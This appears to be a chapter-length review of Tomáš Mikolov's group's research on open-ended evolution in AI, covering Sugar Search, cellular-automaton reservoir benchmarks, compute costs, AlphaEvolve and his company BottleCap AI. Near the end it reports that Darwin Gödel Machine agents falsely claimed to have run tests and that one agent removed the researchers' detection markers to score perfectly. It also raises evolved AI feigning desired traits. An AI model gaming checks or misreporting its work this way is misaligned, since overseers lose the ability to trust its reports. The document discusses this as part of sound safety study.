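The difference in generations between Sugar Search and Novelty Search was statistically significant on the hard maze but not on the super-hard one. The success rates are more informative because the average generation counts exclude failed runs.

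Sugar Search is simpler than Novelty Search, but its designers still influence what counts as new. It worked best with sugar on every pixel, where an agent's score is the number of places it reaches before any other agent. The designers therefore chose position as the thing that should vary when they placed the sugar.

Including the distance to the exit in the score made successful runs faster. With equal weights, the hard maze took 122.4 generations instead of 153.3, though only 30 runs succeeded instead of 35. Solving the maze did not require learning to navigate, since agents without sensors could eventually solve it by memorising a sequence of moves. These agents failed if the starting point changed slightly.

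### From sugar to pixels

Herel and colleagues then tested Sugar Search on Atari video games, a common test for reinforcement learning. In simplified versions where the program knows the agent's position, Sugar Search did much better than score-driven search in Freeway and Ms. Pacman. It did worse in Breakout and Space Invaders, where pursuing points works well. For these games, the researchers had to add new sugar every few frames because returning to an old place can be useful.

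Ordinary Atari games provide only the screen, so the researchers devised Pixel Novelty, which rewards an agent for producing a screen that no agent has yet produced in that generation. On 12 games, they compared it with an evolutionary search driven by the game score and with published results for two reinforcement learners, DQN and A3C. They reported that Pixel Novelty beat both learners in five games.

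The paper's table does not support this for Pixel Novelty. Pixel Novelty beats both learners in four games, Pong, Gravitar, Zaxxon and Venture. The fifth win, in Freeway, came from the score-driven search, which got 30.0 points while Pixel Novelty got 0.4. The Pong average of 24.3 also cannot be an ordinary game score, because the maximum is 21.

The score-driven search beats both reinforcement learners in all five games. It also beats Pixel Novelty in eight of the 12, which contradicts the paper's statement that rewarding new pixels gives the same or better results. Both evolutionary methods needed 20 million frames, compared with 320 million for the reinforcement learners, so the lower frame count is not evidence for rewarding novelty over points.

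In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are hard to find, Pixel Novelty scored 10, the score-driven search scored 0 and DQN scored 50. A changing screen is apparently a poor substitute for sugar as a reward in a maze, where the task is mostly to reach new places.

### Testing how quickly systems learn

A long transient or a varied population does not show that a complex system can learn. In *Benchmarking Learning Efficiency in Deep Reservoir Computing*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2022) tested cellular automata on simple tasks. They used reservoir computing, in which a fixed complex system transforms the input and a simple trained component, the decoder, reads the result.

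With a cellular automaton this works as follows:

1. The program turns each incoming symbol into a pattern of 0s and 1s spread over the row.
2. Wherever this pattern has a 1, the cell below it flips.
3. The automaton runs for a few steps under its usual rule.
4. The decoder receives the resulting rows and computes a weighted sum of their cells for each possible answer.

Training changes only the weights in the decoder. The researchers also tested an echo-state network, a reservoir made from a recurrent neural network with fixed random weights. They compared both with three networks in which they trained all the weights: an ordinary recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with better memory) and a transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

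The first of the ten tasks is to continue a pattern such as 011011. Later ones require counting the As in a string, or answering "Do I hear Paul?" after "I hear John and Paul". The hardest combine several statements with questions about size, colour and number. As in the 2015 roadmap, the aim was to measure how quickly a system learns, not just its final performance.

The measure, called WADE, uses a series of target accuracies α. If T(α) is the number of training steps needed to reach a target, then

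WADE = (1/Σα) × Σ α/T(α).

A target that the system never reaches adds 0, and a perfect result after one step gives a score of 1. The formula strongly favours early progress. Suppose the only targets are 50% and 100%. A learner that reaches 50% after 10 steps and never improves scores (0.5/10)/1.5, or 0.033. Another that reaches 50% after 20 steps and 100% after 40 gets the same score.

This explains much of the contrast in the results, some of which appear below.

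| Task | Automaton: WADE | Transformer: WADE | Automaton: accuracy | Transformer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic pattern | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Counting symbols | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Basic questions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Harder questions | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Several statements | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Several statements and counting | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

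One of the two reservoir systems had the highest WADE score on nine of the ten tasks. The transformer had the highest accuracy on seven, often by a wide margin, so the paper's description of the accuracies as "comparable" is too generous. An accuracy of 66% on yes-or-no questions is not far above guessing.

The automata also had an advantage, because the researchers reported the best elementary rule for each task and the learning speeds don't include the search for it. On the other hand, the fully trained networks could go through the 960 training examples ten times, while the reservoir systems trained on each example once.

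Cisneros and colleagues reported that the reservoir systems learned faster than humans on some tasks. On basic questions, the humans scored 0.15, about half the automaton's score. The humans were the researchers themselves, who saw every word replaced by a random letter and could not take notes. Replacing the words made the comparison fairer by preventing them from using their knowledge of English, but the results reveal little about how people normally learn. The researchers also tried out WADE on real film reviews, where the transformer learned faster than the other models, but they did not include a reservoir system in that test.

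Cisneros reports that the best rules for periodic patterns moved cells sideways, which kept new inputs from overwriting earlier ones. For counting, rule 37 was best, possibly because it stored the count in the width of tree-shaped structures. The ten best counting rules all belong to Hudcová and Mikolov's logarithmic class, if mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 are treated as the same rule. Rule 110 is not among the ten. The features that made an automaton look promising for evolution did not predict success at this task, though an automaton's behaviour when left alone may not matter much here because the input constantly disturbs it.

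The thesis concludes that complex systems are underexplored and could lead to more efficient learning where data or computing power is scarce. The benchmark partly supports this, at least for small tasks and early learning. It is much weaker evidence for the thesis's larger aim of learning without a predefined objective in systems that develop by themselves. In the benchmark, people supply the right answers, the decoder minimises its error on them, and the automaton's rule never changes.

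Cisneros also set out to identify systems with the potential for open-ended growth. The thesis provides ways to look for them but does not demonstrate such growth in any automaton. It also leaves unsolved the problem of steering a complex system without destroying what makes it interesting. The introduction refers to a chapter with further experiments and a theoretical framework for learning in dynamical systems, but the finished thesis does not contain it.

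## 2022 to 2026: the case for evolving AI in the years of large language models

Mikolov gave his fullest explanation of why AI should evolve in an interview published on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interview appeared on the site of BNVKI, the Benelux AI association, and is hosted by TU Delft.

### The argument

Mikolov used the Game of Life as an example to argue that many things that seem complex are by-products of evolution, and that natural intelligence is one of its products. He concluded that people who want to reproduce intelligence should take a similar approach and let AI grow more complex spontaneously.

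The interviewer asked whether evolutionary algorithms could do this. Mikolov replied that they don't capture evolution well, because they do the same job as ordinary training, except that the direction is random rather than calculated, and they tend to stagnate rather quickly. He said that real evolution can be found in complex systems, even deterministic ones.

"I suspect understanding emergence is needed to solve AI," Mikolov said, though he admitted that researchers don't understand this direction well. He thought models able to grow in complexity could be much more powerful and might make machine learning "truly creative". This would require new models, training algorithms and evaluation methods.

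Mikolov's complaints in this interview were mostly about how researchers work. He said they put too much emphasis on results achieved through brute force and follow one another like a herd, possibly building on flawed assumptions. He compared students who compete with technology companies to runners racing against cyclists, and suggested that some benchmarks should limit computing power. He had already complained in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021) that the pressure to publish discourages risky projects. He did not say in the interview that larger models could never reach general intelligence, and the claim that complex systems might be the "next step" towards intelligent language models comes from the interviewer's introduction.

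He also disputed the usual history of deep learning, which credits faster computers and larger datasets. In the interview on TU Delft's site, he said the deciding factor was researchers learning how to use the algorithms correctly. He said his own early code, run on the hardware and data of the 1990s, would have beaten the methods of that time by a large margin. If he is right, better methods can matter more than bigger machines, but this supports trying new ideas in general, not evolution in particular.

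### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution succeeded on Earth, but repeating it may take too much computation to be practical. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra (2020) roughly estimated the amount by multiplying the activity of all animals' nervous systems at a typical moment, about 10²⁵ operations per second, by about a billion years, on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. The result is about 10⁴¹ operations, a hundred trillion times more than a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The estimate doesn't include the bodies and surroundings that a simulation might also need.

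Evolution may also have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that people will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely this happens elsewhere. Octopuses and crows evolved complex behaviour separately from apes, which suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence were not flukes. There is no similar evidence for human-level intelligence, because it evolved only once.

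Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who works on open-ended systems, has replied to the objection that evolution needs too much computation. In *AI-GAs* (2019) he accepted that evolution on Earth took a vast amount, but argued that people could leave out most of the detail and start from methods that already learn efficiently. His "AI-generating algorithms" would learn three things that researchers mostly design by hand: the neural network's structure, how it learns, and the environments it trains in. He expected this to work because learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning.

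The training environments are the part closest to open-ended evolution. POET, a 2019 program that Clune helped develop, generates obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that have to cross them. When a walker can cross one course, the program creates harder variants, and a walker from one course sometimes does well on another.

Mikolov and Clune agree that people should design less and let the computer discover more, but Mikolov wants to start from much simpler components. Clune's approach begins with neural networks and known ways of training them. The Prague group's automata begin with cells and a rule, so the system would have to develop memory, inheritance and learning before it could produce anything intelligent. The objection about the amount of computation required is therefore considerably stronger against Mikolov's approach than against Clune's. The Prague papers contain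 no estimate of how much computation a promising automaton would need.

### Evolution in simple systems

Mikolov's claim that real evolution occurs in deterministic systems goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has yet demonstrated open-ended evolution in a cellular automaton. The Game of Life produces patterns its observers did not expect, but a random starting grid usually settles into still or blinking shapes.

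Researchers have examined a tiny share of the possible rules, mostly on small grids and for short periods. That is one possible reply, but it would remain true after almost any number of failures.

An experiment with very short programs gives Mikolov better support. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with random programs in a minimal language. They repeatedly joined two programs into one that could overwrite its own code, ran it, and split it in two again. Although no score decided which programs survived, programs that copied themselves often appeared and spread, and more complex behaviour followed. This could happen even without random mutations.

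The Prague group had objected that Tierra's designer supplied the ability to self-copy. Here the researchers supplied only instructions that copy single symbols, and whole programs that copied themselves arose from these. The experiment still falls short of what Mikolov wants, because the researchers did not show that complexity kept growing indefinitely. It also paired programs at random, so it doesn't confirm his point about determinism.

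Mikolov's criticism of evolutionary algorithms is fair for many of them, but how soon an algorithm stagnates depends partly on what it rewards, as his group's Sugar Search showed.

### Usefulness and control

A system without an objective could become very complex and still be useless to people. Most organisms on Earth are microbes, and an artificial world could likewise use all its computing power to evolve ever better parasites. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov hoped in 2019 that people could guide the evolution of a complex system, but they did not test this.

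Guidance is also a safety problem. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described a tension between control and creativity. Developers of an ordinary system know its task, so they can at least try to test it in the situations it will meet. An open-ended system is valuable because it produces things its designers did not foresee, and nobody can write a complete test for those in advance. Strict limits would make it safer, but they could also prevent the discoveries it was built to make. The three researchers thought that people who study artificial life could help, since they have long experience with evolving systems.

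Farmers directed the evolution of plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works, which offers some reassurance about evolving AI. But farmers could see the traits they were selecting, generations passed slowly, and the plants and animals couldn't work out which traits the farmers wanted and pretend to have them. An evolving AI might lack all of these safeguards.

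Mikolov seems less worried about AI than some other prominent researchers. Soon after Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in October 2024 for his work on neural networks, Mikolov discussed AI in Prague with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Krutský (2024), in *prg.ai meetup*, reported that both men criticised Hinton's warnings about the dangers of AI. CIIRC's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý* includes the blunter statement "AI is not a threat", but this comes from the podcast host's summary and may not be Mikolov's wording. Mikolov does not seem to have explained how people would control an AI that grew more complex by itself.

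### The record of larger models

At the Prague event Sutton predicted that the dominant approach, which relies heavily on supervised and unsupervised learning, would soon bring diminishing returns. Krutský attributes this forecast to Sutton alone, but he reports that Mikolov and Sutton agreed that supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, may be a necessary part of any evolutionary AI. Mikolov's preferred route may therefore need more human direction than the phrase "evolve spontaneously" suggests.

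The predicted slowdown has not come. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

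AI has also produced major new mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues noted in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

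These results make it hard to argue that AI must evolve spontaneously before it can do difficult original work. They suggest that AI can benefit from evolution more easily by learning from what evolved minds have already written. Mikolov's weaker claim, that growth in complexity could make AI more powerful, may still be true.

The results also do not show that size alone was responsible, because developers changed their methods too, in particular by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Sutton had recommended. This fits Mikolov's view that knowing how to use an algorithm matters as much as computing power. Both examples concern problems that people had chosen, whereas an open-ended system would have to keep finding new problems of its own.

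### Combining the two routes

Some of the most successful evolutionary searches now use language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described one in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. The search then repeats the same cycle:

1. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs from its database and shows them to a language model.
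2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the new program and scores it.
4. Good and varied programs stay in the database and become the basis for later attempts.

One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case applies an algorithm from 1969 twice and needs 7 × 7 = 49. Results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and repeatedly asked the model to improve the same starting program.

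Mikolov's description of evolutionary algorithms fits AlphaEvolve only partly. Its language model has learned from large amounts of human code which changes are likely to make sense, so the changes are not blind. But a person still chooses the score, and there is no reason to continue the search once the score stops improving. AlphaEvolve is a powerful optimiser, but it is not designed for open-ended evolution.

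*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, comes a little closer, with coding agents that rewrite their own code. An archive keeps many earlier versions, so an agent with a mediocre score can still have successful descendants. The best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Evolution improved only the tools and instructions around the agents' language model, which did not change.

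The same work gives a small example of the control problem. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run software tests, and the researchers tried to use evolution to remove this fault. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims.

Automata can also supply training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the output of elementary cellular automata, each model on a single rule. They tested how well the models could learn reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Models trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones. Highly chaotic rules often gave poor results too.

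This is an unexpected use for the Prague group's search for interesting rules, since a measure of complexity could help select such data. It differs from Mikolov's original idea, however, because a neural network learns to predict the automaton by ordinary training, as it would learn to predict text, and the automaton itself does not evolve or become intelligent.

### BottleCap AI

Mikolov's own recent work also concerns language models. In April 2025 he and Jaroslav Beck, who co-founded the studio behind the game Beat Saber, started BottleCap AI, a Prague company that aims to make leading language models 100 times more efficient. Its senior scientist is David Herel, lead author of the Sugar Search paper. A month later the company announced an algorithm that cut training costs by up to 50%, but did not describe how it worked. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million and released a news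 app, Pulse, which runs on the company's own model, CAP1.

BottleCap AI is more openly critical of scaling than Mikolov was in 2023. In its funding announcement, the company wrote that adding computing power works only up to a point, after which costs explode and "true reasoning barely improves". The complaint about cost is reasonable, but the claim about reasoning is hard to reconcile with METR's results and the Yang–Mills proof.

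The company's later models are existing language models modified to write less. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so using fewer tokens makes answers cheaper. In *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu* (2026), Sedlák described two free models, modified versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next. Each uses almost 39% fewer tokens on average, reportedly with little loss of accuracy. Paid versions save 60% to 62%. Sedlák reported in *Český AI model od Mikolova a Becka má přes 300 tisíc stažení* that another of the company's modified models had passed 300,000 downloads.

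A saving of 39% lets a user get about 1.6 times as many answers from the same number of tokens, and a saving of 62% about 2.6 times as many. These gains are useful but far less than hundredfold. They also depend on scaling, because much larger companies paid to train the original models.

BottleCap AI's emphasis on efficiency is consistent with Mikolov's old complaint about brute force. But the company's website does not mention evolution or complex systems, and he does not seem to have explained publicly how its work fits his earlier view.
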